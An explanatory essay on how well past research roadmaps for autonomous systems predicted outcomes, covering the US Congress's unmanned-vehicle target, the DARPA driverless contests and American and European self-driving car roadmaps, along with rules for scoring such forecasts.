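# How well past research roadmaps for autonomous systems predicted which problems would be solved

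## What a research roadmap is and how its forecasts are scored

A research roadmap is a document that lists the problems a field should work on, usually in order and often with dates. Since about 2000, governments, research councils and AI safety groups have published many of them for autonomous systems (driverless vehicles, robots and AI programs that act without a person directing each step). Many of the dates in the older roadmaps have passed, so we can compare the plans with what happened. Research groups are still writing new roadmaps, especially for making advanced AI systems safe, and the record of the older ones can help readers judge how far to trust them. That record needs careful reading, because few roadmap authors wrote with the expectation that someone would check their work later.

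### Roadmaps and grand challenges

Roadmapping comes from industry. Motorola took it up in the 1970s to match its research spending to its future products, and Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, reproduces the first chart the company published, which plotted car radios ten years ahead. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, trace the practice further back, to NASA, Boeing and the US Air Force, among others. Companies mostly kept their roadmaps secret. In 1992 the semiconductor industry published the first roadmap for a whole sector. Phaal cites a later survey that found more than 2,000 public roadmaps, in fields from energy to pure science.

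Bob Galvin, who ran Motorola when it adopted roadmapping, defined a roadmap as "an extended look at the future of a chosen field of inquiry". In a passage that Kerr and Phaal quote, he said that roadmaps communicate visions, attract resources from business and government, stimulate investigations and monitor progress. Only monitoring depends much on whether the dates are right. A more recent academic definition, in *Roadmapping and Roadmaps*, is "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". Intent is not quite the same as expectation, since a laboratory can intend to reach a goal by 2030 while its staff privately give it a one-in-five chance.

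People from universities, companies and government write robotics roadmaps, often together. *Robotics Roadmaps from Around the World*, a series from the robotics society of the engineering association IEEE, includes an example led by each group. Academics led the US National Robotics Roadmap, which encouraged federal spending on robots that work alongside people. Industry led the European agenda of the association ADRA, which won a funding track for "physical AI" in the EU's research programme. The Chinese government wrote Made in China 2025, an industrial plan with goals for robotics. A government plan directs research institutes and encourages investors, while a paper by a coalition of researchers mainly sets out a shared vision for the field. Since many roadmaps also go to the agencies that pay for the work, some critics read them as pleas for funding.

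A grand challenge is a single hard goal that someone sets publicly to focus a field's effort, sometimes with a prize. *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing* (Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2026) starts its history with Britain's Longitude Act of 1714, which offered a prize for a way to calculate a ship's longitude at sea. It also includes Raymond Orteig's 1919 prize for a flight across the Atlantic, which Charles Lindbergh won in 1927. The Obama White House's *21st Century Grand Challenges* initiative defined them loosely as "ambitious but achievable goals". Tony Hoare's definition in *The Verifying Compiler* (2003) was stricter. He wanted a significant part of a research community to commit itself to a common goal that a team effort could reach within a predicted timescale, with a clear measure of success or failure that anyone could apply at any time.

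Many challenges have no such measure. In 2002 a conference held by the Computing Research Association, a North American body, produced five challenges, including "Systems you can count on" and "A teacher for every learner". Regli and colleagues find progress on the five difficult to assess because most are not specific and have no metrics. A year later, the association's conference on trustworthy computing proposed to eradicate within a decade denial-of-service attacks, which disable a website by flooding it with traffic. Because that goal had a deadline and a clear condition for failure, participants who looked back twenty years later could conclude that the field had not met it.

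### Three kinds of statement

Roadmap authors mix forecasts with demands and recommendations, and these need different treatment.

A milestone is one stated result that a roadmap's authors expect by a given year or stage. Its horizon is the number of years between the forecast and the date it names, so a 2010 plan with a milestone for 2020 has a horizon of ten years. Anyone can score a milestone once its date has passed, provided the wording is precise enough. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grantmaker's review of old forecasting exercises, gives examples of both precise and vague wording. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is precise enough to score. A 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 is too vague, because nobody said how accurate a reliable forecast has to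 be. Another 1964 forecast, that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, is also too vague to score.

Forecasters can make up for vague wording by naming a judge in advance, so that the forecast becomes a prediction of how the judge will rule. Open Philanthropy warns that this is often prohibitively expensive. Without a judge, the scorer has to interpret the forecast. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than those from other sources.

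The claim that a problem "must be solved before Y" can be read as a forecast about order. It is false if Y arrives while the problem is still open. If Y arrives after the problem is solved, the claim is only weakly supported, because Y might have arrived without the solution. If neither has happened, the claim can't be scored yet.

On the other reading, the statement is a demand. Suppose an author writes that engineers must prove a car's software safe before the car carries passengers, and a company carries passengers without that proof. The company ignored the demand, which doesn't make the author wrong about the future. A scorer can record only whether people heeded the demand and what followed.

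Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) asked ten senior US Army scientists to check forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Where a forecaster had written that a technology was possible if some line of research made enough progress, Kott and Perconti replaced the sentence with an unconditional prediction that the technology would be available. This made the forecast scorable, but it held forecasters to claims they had hedged.

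No missed date or other event can refute a roadmap's claim that **"this is worth funding."** The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) nonetheless offers a standard for judging it. The report treats forecasts as aids to decisions, so a forecast succeeds if the decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it, whether or not it was accurate. That is a sensible aim for a funder, but applying it requires estimating what would have happened if nobody had read the roadmap.

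Kott and Perconti took a more practical approach and checked whether each forecast pointed to an area that had since made significant advances and still attracted active investment. This test is lenient because roadmaps exist partly to attract money, so continued investment may show only that a roadmap succeeded as advocacy. A hard problem can also draw funding for decades because nobody solves it. When a roadmap recommends funding a topic, a scorer can give at most a reasoned opinion on whether the topic turned out to matter.

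### Capability problems and assurance problems

"Solved" also means different things for different problems. Solving a capability problem means getting a system to do a task at all, while solving an assurance problem means showing, with enough evidence to rely on, that the system will behave acceptably.

One driverless trip across a city is strong evidence of capability for that trip, but very little evidence of assurance, which depends on rare failures. Suppose a car has a probability *p* of a serious error in each mile, independently of the other miles. The chance of *n* miles without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. To rule out an error rate of *p* or worse with 95% confidence, engineers need that chance to fall below 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* error-free miles. For a rate of one error in a hundred million miles, that is about 300 million miles,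 and a substantial change to the software can force them to restart the count.

A successful trial can count as solving a capability problem. Solving an assurance problem requires evidence that justifies relying on the system, such as a proof, or a method for producing that evidence, such as a test regime. A milestone such as "safe autonomous driving by 2020" combines both kinds of problem, so a scorer has to separate them before judging whether it was met.

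### Four questions for each milestone

The same four questions apply to a milestone from an army's vehicle plan or an AI safety group's agenda, though the two have little in common. They are whether anyone solved the problem, when they solved it, whether they did it by the expected route, and what the roadmap omitted.

The answer to the first question has two grades, "demonstrated" if a system worked in a trial and "deployed" if people use it regularly outside trials. Two standard scales grade results more finely. One is NASA's technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from a basic principle to a system with a record in operation.

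| TRL | What exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists have observed the basic principle |
| 2 | Someone has worked out a concept or application |
| 3 | Analysis and experiments support the key function |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory |
| 5 | Components work together in a realistic setting |
| 6 | A prototype works in a realistic setting |
| 7 | A prototype works in the setting where people will use it |
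| 8 | The finished system has passed its tests and demonstrations |
| 9 | The system has succeeded in real operations |

Demonstration corresponds roughly to levels 6 to 8. Deployment requires a little more than level 9, because a system can succeed on a few missions without entering regular use.

The engineering society SAE International has a separate scale for road vehicles, which sorts them by how much of the driving the human still does.

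| SAE level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The human drives; the system may warn or briefly intervene |
| 1 | The system steers or controls speed; the human does the rest |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human supervises throughout |
| 3 | The system drives under set conditions; the human takes over on request |
| 4 | The system drives under set conditions and needs no human to take over |
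| 5 | The system drives anywhere a human could |

A forecast of "self-driving cars" is nearly impossible to score unless it specifies a level on the SAE scale of driving automation. A level 4 taxi service in part of one city could fulfil the forecast or fall far short of it, depending on how the term is interpreted. The SAE scale also doesn't measure how safely a car drives, so reaching a high level doesn't show that an assurance problem has been solved.

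To score a forecast's timing, a scorer compares the date in the roadmap with the year of the first demonstration and the year of deployment. Verdicts of "unsolved" go out of date. For example, *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, listed a championship chess program as completed and a Go program of professional standard as "too difficult". In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals.

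The route is the technical approach the authors expected to solve the problem. It needs a separate score because roadmaps direct money towards methods as well as goals. If a roadmap's authors expected robots to recognise objects using hand-written rules, but engineers reached the goal on time by training neural networks on photographs, the forecast date was right but the funding advice was poor.

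An omission is a problem or method that proved important but that the roadmap did not mention. Kott and Perconti did not count omissions. They call this a profound limitation of their study and of the forecasting literature generally, because they consider failing to foresee a technology just as serious as forecasting one that never arrives. Omissions are hard to score fairly because, in hindsight, it is always possible to list more things that a roadmap left out. Motorola partly guarded against omissions by including in its roadmaps a "minority report" for promising ideas that lacked consensus or a persuasive advocate.

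### Three published scoring rules

Researchers who score forecasts in bulk have mostly concentrated on the first two questions. Fye and colleagues scored timing and, according to Kott and Perconti, counted a forecast as right if the event fell within 30% of the forecast's horizon either side of the named year. For a forecast made in year *m* about year *t*, an event in year *e* counts if |*e* − *t*| ≤ 0.3 × (*t* − *m*). This allows eighteen months either side for a five-year forecast and six years for a twenty-year one.

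Kott and Perconti scored availability instead. They counted a technology as available if, by the named year and in any technologically developed country, a prototype had reached TRL 8, a company offered the system for sale, or someone had it in operational use, even experimentally. They chose TRL 8 over TRL 9 because armies can prove a system in operations only when there is a conflict, which depends on politics, and they wanted to score the technology separately. They also avoided measures of adoption because those mix the maturity of a technology with market conditions. As a result, one experimental vehicle gets the same score as a fleet.

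Their other rule allows partial credit. An expert may rate a forecast as not true at all (0), somewhat true (0.20 to 0.25), half true (0.50), mostly true (0.75 to 0.80) or entirely true (1). This suits forecasts that came partly true, but it relies more on judgement. In the published ratings for the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six experts gave 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. Where experts disagreed, Kott and Perconti adopted the prevailing view rather than the average, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

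These rules also don't account for forecasters' confidence, because forecasters seldom stated it. Open Philanthropy points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they gave each forecast 50% confidence, but badly if they gave each 90%. The rules don't adjust for difficulty either, so a cautious author who lists only easy milestones will outscore an ambitious one.

A hypothetical example shows how much the verdicts can differ. A roadmap published in 2010 forecasts that by 2020 driverless lorries will carry freight between two cities by day and by night. In 2020 a haulier starts experimental daytime runs with paying freight and nobody aboard. Night runs start in 2022, and a regular service starts in 2025.

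Under the 30% rule, a ten-year forecast can be off by three years either way, so the window runs from 2017 to 2023. Lorries first met the whole milestone in 2022, so the forecast is right. A scorer who takes "carry freight" to mean a regular service would date the event to 2025 and call the forecast wrong. Under a strict availability rule, the forecast is wrong because no such lorry ran at night in 2020. With partial credit, an expert might give it 0.5 for the daytime half, or 0.75 if they think driving by day was most of the problem.

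Suppose the haulier had started both day and night runs in 2015. The forecast would get full credit under the availability rule but would be wrong under the 30% rule, because it was five years out. Open Philanthropy had a similar problem with a follow-up study it commissioned on the model of Fye and colleagues. Treating every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about year Y produced counterintuitive judgements. "By 2020" usually means "no later than 2020", and most readers would not fault a forecaster because the lorries came early.

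The verdict under each of the three rules would stay the same if the roadmap had predicted that the lorries would follow magnets buried in the road, but the haulier used cameras and machine learning instead. It would also stay the same if the service depended on remote staff to rescue stuck lorries, a job the roadmap never mentioned.

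## The US military's target for driverless vehicles and the DARPA contests

In October 2000 the US Congress set a goal for the armed forces to field enough "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" that by 2015 "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The provision, section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001, also called for a third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind enemy lines, to fly without crews by 2010.

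Both goals are easier to check than most milestones because each has a number, a category and a year. Congress asked for a share of the vehicles in service, so a successful trial would not count. The Army could in principle have met the goal with remotely driven vehicles that had no autonomy.

Later writers often changed the target when they restated it. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) described it as a mandate that one in three future Army systems be unmanned. FedScoop, a news site, later put it at 30% of all Army vehicles. The Army could meet a target for future systems while keeping its old tanks in service, whereas a target for all vehicles would also cover thousands of trucks.

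Congress continued to push for unmanned systems. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) quotes a Senate committee's proposal that anyone starting a new crewed weapons programme should first certify that an unmanned system could not do the job. Congress also ordered the Pentagon to assess its progress towards the two goals, according to a briefing from NDIA, a defence industry association.

### The 2002 study of Army ground vehicles

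The Army had asked the Council whether robot technology would be ready for Future Combat Systems, a planned family of crewed and uncrewed vehicles linked by a network. The Army wanted the first vehicles in service as early as 2010 but had not decided what its robots should do. So the committee devised four example vehicles and estimated when each would reach TRL 6, the level at which a prototype works in a realistic setting.

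| Vehicle | Job | Control | TRL 6 by fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Searches buildings and tunnels | A soldier drives it remotely | 2005 |
| Donkey | Carries supplies for a small unit | It follows a leader or an electronic trail | 2009 |
| Wingman | Scouts and fights beside a crewed vehicle | It drives itself and carries out assigned missions | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | Finds and attacks targets as a team | The vehicles coordinate over a network with little human control | 2025 |

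The committee called these dates optimistic. In the chapter *Roadmaps to the Future*, it explained that the dates assumed engineers would close every technical gap on time, including the difficult and risky ones. Elsewhere it warned that making research software fit for soldiers to use could add three years or more. Even on the optimistic dates, the Wingman would become a working prototype only in 2015, the year by which Congress wanted a third of the fleet to be unmanned, so the Army could not reach the goal with vehicles that drove and fought on their own.

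The committee rated the underlying technologies in another chapter, *Autonomous Behavior Technologies*. Its ratings varied widely within each field, depending on what the vehicle had to do.

| Technology | A mature part | An immature part |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Avoiding obstacles off-road by day at 40 km/h: TRL 5 | The same at 120 km/h: TRL 1 |
| Navigation | Satellite positioning with motion sensors: TRL 9 | Combining navigation with perception, planning and communications: TRL 1 or 2 |
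| Planning | A route for one vehicle: TRL 5 | Joint routes for ground vehicles and aircraft: TRL 1 |
| Cooperation | Following a leader: TRL 6 | Teamwork of the kind Hunter-Killer needed: TRL 2 or 3 |
| Learning | Simple adaptive algorithms: TRL 3 or 4 | Machine learning in general: TRL 1 or 2 |

The committee told the Army to put perception first. Clinton Kelly, an engineer who worked on the study, explained why perception is difficult in AFCEA's *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*. A Humvee needs about 60 feet to stop from 20 miles per hour and 110 feet from 40. At the higher speed it must also avoid smaller objects, down to about four inches across, so its sensors must pick out finer detail at a greater distance. That requires a narrow field of view, but the vehicle also needs a wide one in case it has to swerve. Ditches are harder to see than rocks, and in 2002 a vehicle could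 not detect a ditch less than a metre wide from more than about 20 metres away.

Driving in traffic looked even further off. The committee noted that American drivers average tens of thousands of hours between crashes that injure someone, and it doubted that a robot could reliably drive for six minutes in moderate to heavy traffic without help. The Army planned for 70 to 85% of vehicle movement to be on roads, but its researchers had paid little attention to road driving.

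The committee expected integration to be the greatest technical challenge, because parts that work separately can still fail when combined. It also found that nobody had measured performance properly. The Army had demonstrated two generations of experimental vehicles, Demo II and Demo III, but had no data to establish whether the second drove better than the first. The committee rated technologies lower because most of the demonstrations had taken place in good weather on known terrain.

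### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

The committee wanted the Army to set up a "skunk works", a small dedicated team under one manager. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, took nearly the opposite approach in 2003, when it announced a cash prize for an open race between driverless vehicles, partly to speed progress towards the congressional goal. The race fits Tony Hoare's strict definition of a grand challenge well, since anyone could see whether a vehicle had crossed the finish line in time.

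Fifteen teams qualified for the first Grand Challenge in March 2004. The course ran 142 miles through the Mojave Desert, and vehicles had ten hours to complete it. Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm went furthest, getting stuck after a little over seven miles.

DARPA repeated the contest in October 2005 over a new 132-mile route with dry lake beds and mountain passes. It chose 23 finalists from 195 registered teams. Stanford University's car Stanley won in just under seven hours, three other vehicles finished within the time limit, and a fifth finished late. All but one of the finalists went farther than Sandstorm had the year before.

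Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, explained the winning methods in *Toward Robotic Cars*. Stanley carried five laser scanners, a colour camera, radar for distant obstacles and a satellite receiver. It estimated its position by combining readings from the satellite receiver and from wheel and motion sensors with a Kalman filter, a standard method for merging noisy measurements.

The lasers built up a three-dimensional cloud of points, which the software searched for vertical obstacles. A small error in the car's estimated position or tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. The software calculated the probability that an obstacle was real, given the likely errors, and marked that part of the map as blocked only when the probability passed a threshold.

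The lasers reached only about 26 metres (85 feet), less than the 110 feet Kelly gave for stopping a Humvee at 40 miles per hour. To compensate, Stanley's software learned as it drove the colour and texture of ground just ahead that the lasers had shown to be clear, then looked for similar ground further away in the camera image. It repeated this ten times a second, so it could adapt when the surface changed from gravel to sand. Thrun credits the method with extending the detection range by up to 200 metres and letting Stanley travel safely at almost 40 miles per hour.

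Better methods explain only part of the improvement. The returning teams had another eighteen months to test their vehicles, and the route was different, so the two races are not directly comparable. Still, the jump from seven miles to 132 shows that the 2004 result was a poor guide to how close the field was to success, although many observers had taken it as proof that the technology was not ready.

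The Council's committee had recommended merging data from several sensors, as Stanley did, but it had rated machine learning among the least mature technologies. It expected learning to need "much longer than 20 years" before it belonged in a military system with a weapon, mainly because engineers could not inspect what a system had learned or show that it had not picked up some harmful habit. Despite these concerns, a learned classifier helped Stanley cross a desert three years later. The committee did name perception as one of the most promising uses of learning, so its main error was underestimating how soon learning would become useful.

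### What the Urban Challenge tested and left out

In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to the streets of a disused air force base in California. Eleven robots competed over about 60 miles alongside roughly three dozen human-driven cars, and all had to obey California traffic rules. Six robots finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss came first and Stanford's Junior second.

The robots now had to track moving vehicles, wait their turn at junctions and choose their own routes. Junior found moving objects by comparing successive laser scans, since a space that was empty in one scan and occupied in the next probably held a car. If two vehicles blocked a junction for long enough, Junior's software gradually relaxed the normal driving rules until it found a way round.

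This was a remarkable result five years after the Council's committee had doubted that a robot could last six minutes. But the committee had moderate to heavy traffic in mind, and DARPA had made the streets much simpler than ordinary ones, with no pedestrians or traffic lights. DARPA also gave every team a detailed map with speed limits and the layout of junctions, so the robots did not have to read signs. Thrun pointed out that none of the contests had tested changes such as new lanes or construction zones, and that components had to become "orders of magnitude more reliable". The contests had solved a capability problem under set conditions but had made almost no progress on the assurance problem.

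### The Robotics Challenge

In 2012, a year after the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, DARPA launched a contest for robots that could work in a disaster zone. The tasks suited human-shaped machines because the robots had to use places and tools made for people. At the finals in June 2015, each of the 23 teams had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Operators guided the robots remotely over a connection that DARPA deliberately interrupted.

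Three robots completed all eight tasks. The South Korean institute KAIST won with a robot that took about 45 minutes and could kneel and roll on wheels, which let it avoid much of the risk of walking. Many others fell over, some while opening the door. A person could have finished the course in a few minutes. DARPA used much the same kind of contest as in the desert, but no industry comparable to self-driving cars followed within the next few years.

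### The score in 2015 and afterwards

In 2015 almost none of the Army's ground combat vehicles were unmanned, and its regular units had no unmanned tanks or infantry fighting vehicles. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, conceded that the Army would fall well short of the target. She called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*.

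The United States also missed the aircraft goal as written, because it had no unmanned deep-strike fleet in 2010. A scorer who read the goal loosely could call it nearly met, since almost a third of US military aircraft were unmanned by 2012. Most of these, however, were small reconnaissance drones that soldiers launched by hand.

Future Combat Systems was the Army's main hope for large ground robots. In May 2009, *The time has come for military ground robots* (Keller, 2009) reported that the programme was helping to build momentum "like never before" for buying such vehicles in large numbers. The Pentagon cancelled the programme the following month, after the Army had spent about $18 billion on it. The Army continued some of the programme's robots as separate projects, but in 2011 it dropped the last version of the MULE, a wheeled vehicle meant to carry loads or weapons.

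The Council's four vehicles did better than the congressional target at first, and then worse as they needed more autonomy.

- **Searcher** arrived on time in its basic form. By the mid-2000s soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan were using remotely controlled robots to inspect and disarm roadside bombs. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots* counted thousands of military robots in the two countries, on land, at sea and in the air.
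- **Donkey** was roughly on time as a demonstration. In 2011 the Army tried out a load carrier in Afghanistan that could follow soldiers. It took until 2019 to order equipment carriers in quantity, and soldiers mainly steer those by remote control.
- **Wingman** missed its date. The nearest equivalent, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, reached soldiers' trials in the early 2020s, and its operators still did most of the driving remotely. The Army halted the programme in 2025, when its leaders objected to paying millions of dollars for a vehicle that a cheap drone could destroy, and it began looking for cheaper commercial vehicles.
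- **Hunter-Killer** did not appear by 2025.

Off-road autonomy improved in the meantime. In 2023 driverless vehicles in RACER, a later DARPA programme, crossed rough ground in Texas at up to 30 miles per hour (about 48 km/h), a little faster than the Council's target for the Donkey and half its target for the Wingman. But eleven years after the congressional deadline, far fewer than a third of the Army's combat vehicles are unmanned.

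Ground robots have spread fastest in Ukraine, where most are remotely operated rather than autonomous. Ukrainian units use them to carry ammunition, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fire machine guns. Ukraine's government planned to supply 15,000 of them in 2025. By 2026 they had become a routine way to supply positions where aerial drones would quickly find and attack a crewed truck. Most are cheap, lightly protected carts, so they provide little evidence about whether robots could replace tanks, but they fit the 2000 act's phrase "remotely controlled technology" much better than the vehicles the Army spent billions trying to develop.

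### Technology, procurement or demand

The Army had no Wingman in 2015 because the technology was not ready. That does not fully explain why the Army missed the target, because engineers could already drive a vehicle by remote control in 2000. Remote control had serious limits, since terrain can block a radio link and an enemy can jam it. But the Army never seriously tried to reach the target by converting existing vehicles to remote control, even for jobs where a short radio link would have been enough.

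The 2015 date would have been unrealistic even if the technology had worked, because armies replace vehicles slowly. An army that replaces its combat vehicles evenly over forty years would replace 37.5% of them in the fifteen years to 2015. For a third of the fleet to be unmanned by then, almost nine in ten of the new vehicles would have to be unmanned from the start. If unmanned vehicles began to arrive only in 2010, the first date for Future Combat Systems, the army could replace 12.5% of its fleet with them by 2015, well short of a third. Only a crash programme or a mass conversion of old vehicles could have met the goal, and Congress ordered neither.

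Demand was also weak. The Council's committee reported that the Army command responsible for stating soldiers' needs remained sceptical, and judged this scepticism justified when advocates promised that robots would replace troops. Each vehicle might need four or more people to operate and maintain it. A commander who replaced a crewed vehicle with a robot could therefore need more soldiers, though fewer of them would be in danger.

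Soldiers got robots quickly where they wanted them. Roadside bombs created a need for a machine that could approach a suspicious object, and a slow robot on a short radio link was good enough. The Department of Defense's *FY 2009-2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009) lists 22 ground systems, at least six for clearing mines or disposing of bombs. Larger vehicles also had supporters. Breaking Defense's *Budget Cuts Forces Reboot of Army UAS Plan* (2011) describes a general named Lynch, who had lost soldiers under his command, calling for unmanned supply convoys and tanks. At the same event, another general said that armed robots would require the country to face the moral questions they raise. Those questions gave the Army another reason to begin with unarmed robots.

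Congress set a single target covering both remotely driven vehicles and vehicles that had to cross open country and fight by themselves. The bomb-disposal robots and Ukraine's supply carts suggest that demand mattered more than technology for the remotely driven vehicles. For the others, the limits of the technology would have been enough on their own to make the military miss the target.

### Why civilian driving gained most

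The contests had a much larger effect on civilian cars. Google started its self-driving project in 2009 with Thrun in charge and hired other contest veterans. The project eventually led to robotaxi services.

Civilian developers also had an easier problem. The Council's committee had warned that a technology could look advanced in good weather, on known terrain, with difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interfering. A taxi company can choose many of those conditions. It can map a few districts in advance, keep its cars there and suspend service in a storm. An army has to go where the enemy is, possibly without satellite positioning, and must expect the enemy to block the road. Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, similarly warned in FedScoop around 2020 that ground operations remained especially difficult and that machines would keep facing new problems on urban battlefields.

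Differences in funding widened the gap. Kelly complained that US defence spending on the problem came in bursts that peaked at about $5 million a year, and he thought $10 million a year for five years would let one dedicated team make "astounding progress". That estimate now looks far too low, since companies later spent billions on the easier civilian version. They could justify the expense because millions of people already paid for car journeys, and a vehicle that worked in one city could earn money there before it worked anywhere else.

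## Roadmaps for self-driving cars

By the early 2010s, engineers who had competed in the DARPA contests were testing driverless cars on public roads, and other researchers were setting dates for what the cars would do next. American roboticists published driving goals in 2013 with horizons of five, ten and fifteen years. In 2014, Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* collected forecasts from twenty experts. The main European plan was the 2015 *Automated Driving Roadmap* from ERTRAC, an advisory council whose members include carmakers, suppliers and research groups.

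### The American milestones of 2013

*A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) drew on workshops with more than 160 people from industry, universities and government. It places its driving goals in the manufacturing chapter, under "autonomous navigation", because they cover mines, warehouses and factory deliveries as well as city streets. It gives its dates for these goals as examples of what was possible and says that safe navigation would take significant investment. The milestones are therefore conditional forecasts, but companies later spent billions on driverless cars, so it seems fair to treat the condition as met.

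Each milestone bundles several claims, which need separate scores.

| Clause | Due | At the due date | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives in any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads | 2018 | Missed; trials in some cities | Missed; driverless taxis serve parts of some cities |
| Drives about as safely as a human | 2018 | Too little evidence | Good evidence on injuries, within those areas |
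| Beats humans in mines or construction zones | 2018 | In regular use in mines | In regular use in mines; roadworks still cause failures |
| Beats humans at reversing into loading docks, parallel parking and emergency braking | 2018 | Partly met | Partly met |
| Drives in any city and on unpaved roads | 2023 | Missed | Missed |
| Has limited ability off-road | 2023 | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
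| Is as safe as the average human-driven car | 2023 | Early evidence from few miles | Good evidence on injuries, too little on deaths |
| Copes when other vehicles break down or behave unexpectedly | 2023 | Partly met | Partly met |
| Tows broken-down vehicles | 2023 | Missed | Missed |
| Reaches a safe state if sensors fail | 2023 | Deployed in limited areas | Deployed in limited areas |

The roadmap was least accurate in the clauses that contain the word "any". In December 2018 Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened a taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers at the wheel. In 2020 it began offering driverless rides to the public within a limited area. According to the encyclopaedia article *Self-driving car*, no system could drive itself everywhere as of late 2025.

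The roadmap's predictions were more accurate for simple environments or narrow tasks. Caterpillar's plan to put driverless trucks into some mines by 2015 was already known when the roadmap was written, so the mining prediction was fairly safe. ERTRAC recorded that Rio Tinto had 53 such trucks in Western Australia by 2015, supervised by a controller in Perth. Cars that could steer themselves into a parking space or brake automatically in an emergency were also on sale by then. Vehicles in DARPA's RACER programme fulfilled the off-road prediction by crossing rough ground in 2023, although no single vehicle combined off-road and city driving.

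The fifteen-year milestone, due in 2028, is for vehicles to drive in any environment where humans can and to learn by themselves to handle unfamiliar conditions, such as extreme weather. This looks very unlikely, since companies still enter new cities one at a time and their engineers retrain and test the software before releasing it. Strangely, the milestone's safety clause requires robots to be safer and more predictable than a human with less than a year's driving experience. New drivers crash far more often than average ones, so a car could pass this safety test while failing the ten-year one.

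### A ten-year goal that moved

The 2013 document was the second of four editions. In a talk about the first edition, from 2009, Henrik Christensen, the roboticist who led the updates, had already listed autonomous navigation among the key capabilities (Christensen, 2011).

The third edition came out in the autumn of 2016 and kept the ten-year driving goal, which moved the due date from 2023 to 2026. The wording quoted in Xconomy's *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies* (2016) is almost the same as in 2013, but without the line about towing.

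Yet *New U.S. Robotics Roadmap calls for regulation, research and education* (2016), an announcement from Christensen's university, UC San Diego, said that progress on self-driving cars had "far outpaced" the 2013 predictions. If so, the new roadmap should have set an earlier date for the ten-year goal, but it set one three years later.

Progress on self-driving cars looked different depending on the measure. The number of companies, test cars and miles had grown quickly since 2013. Thomas (2017), in a lecture on driverless cars, cited Google's report that its software had disengaged, or handed control back to the safety driver, 341 times in 424,331 miles on public roads, about once every 1,240 miles. That rate had improved markedly from quarter to quarter.

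The same cars fell far short of what a driverless service needs. Earlier in 2016, *Next Generation Robotics* (Christensen, Okamura et al., 2016) had noted that a car could drive itself for 1.5 million miles but relied on detailed maps and coped poorly with bad weather. It warned that many robotics demonstrations worked only under tightly constrained conditions. In the university's announcement, Christensen pointed out that human drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents. Google's 1.5 million miles were 1.5% of that distance, and its cars had safety drivers ready to prevent crashes.

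The repetition may also be an oversight. More than 150 people contributed to the 2016 edition, and it is easy to carry over an old paragraph in a document of that size. A goal described as "ten years" away then gets a new target date each time the paragraph is reprinted, without anyone having chosen that date. Either way, scorers should use the first date and treat the repeat as a sign that it was too early.

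The repeated goal, scored as a forecast for 2026, does slightly better than the original because there is now real evidence about injuries. It still fails on "any city" and on unpaved roads. Christensen also made a bolder prediction in 2016, when he told an audience that children born that year, who will turn sixteen in 2032, would never have to learn to drive.

The fourth edition, the Computing Community Consortium's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2020), gives no dated driving milestones in its discussion of transport, although it sets five-, ten- and fifteen-year goals for robot hands. It predicts "major changes" in transport within five to ten years and notes that Waymo was "promising level 5 autonomy", although the company's service was Level 4. Most of the discussion concerns safety, including the goals of driving around the clock in all conditions and going at least 10 million miles between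 major accidents. These goals are better than those of 2013 because they describe what a service needs, but they have no dates, so we can't judge whether they were met on time.

### Three European paths

ERTRAC adopted the SAE levels, which makes its roadmap easier to interpret, and expected automation to arrive by three paths.

Private cars would move up the levels of automation one at a time, starting from features already on sale, such as cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front. Next would come two Level 3 systems for motorways, a "Traffic Jam Chauffeur" for queues at up to 60 km/h and a "Highway Chauffeur" for driving at up to 130 km/h. A Level 4 "Highway Pilot" would not need the driver as a backup anywhere on the motorway, and eventually cars would drive themselves from door to door.

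Trucks would begin by platooning, or driving close together in a convoy to reduce air resistance. In the simplest version, a radio link lets the second truck brake and accelerate with the first while its driver still steers. ERTRAC expected fuel savings of 10 to 15%, and recommended starting with two trucks and keeping a driver in each. Later versions would steer themselves, and eventually trucks would need no driver.

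Urban vehicles would take the opposite approach to private cars, starting with full automation at low speed. Small "cybercars" and buses would run at up to 40 km/h on dedicated or segregated routes, then move gradually into ordinary traffic. Driverless pods were already carrying passengers along their own track at Heathrow Airport.

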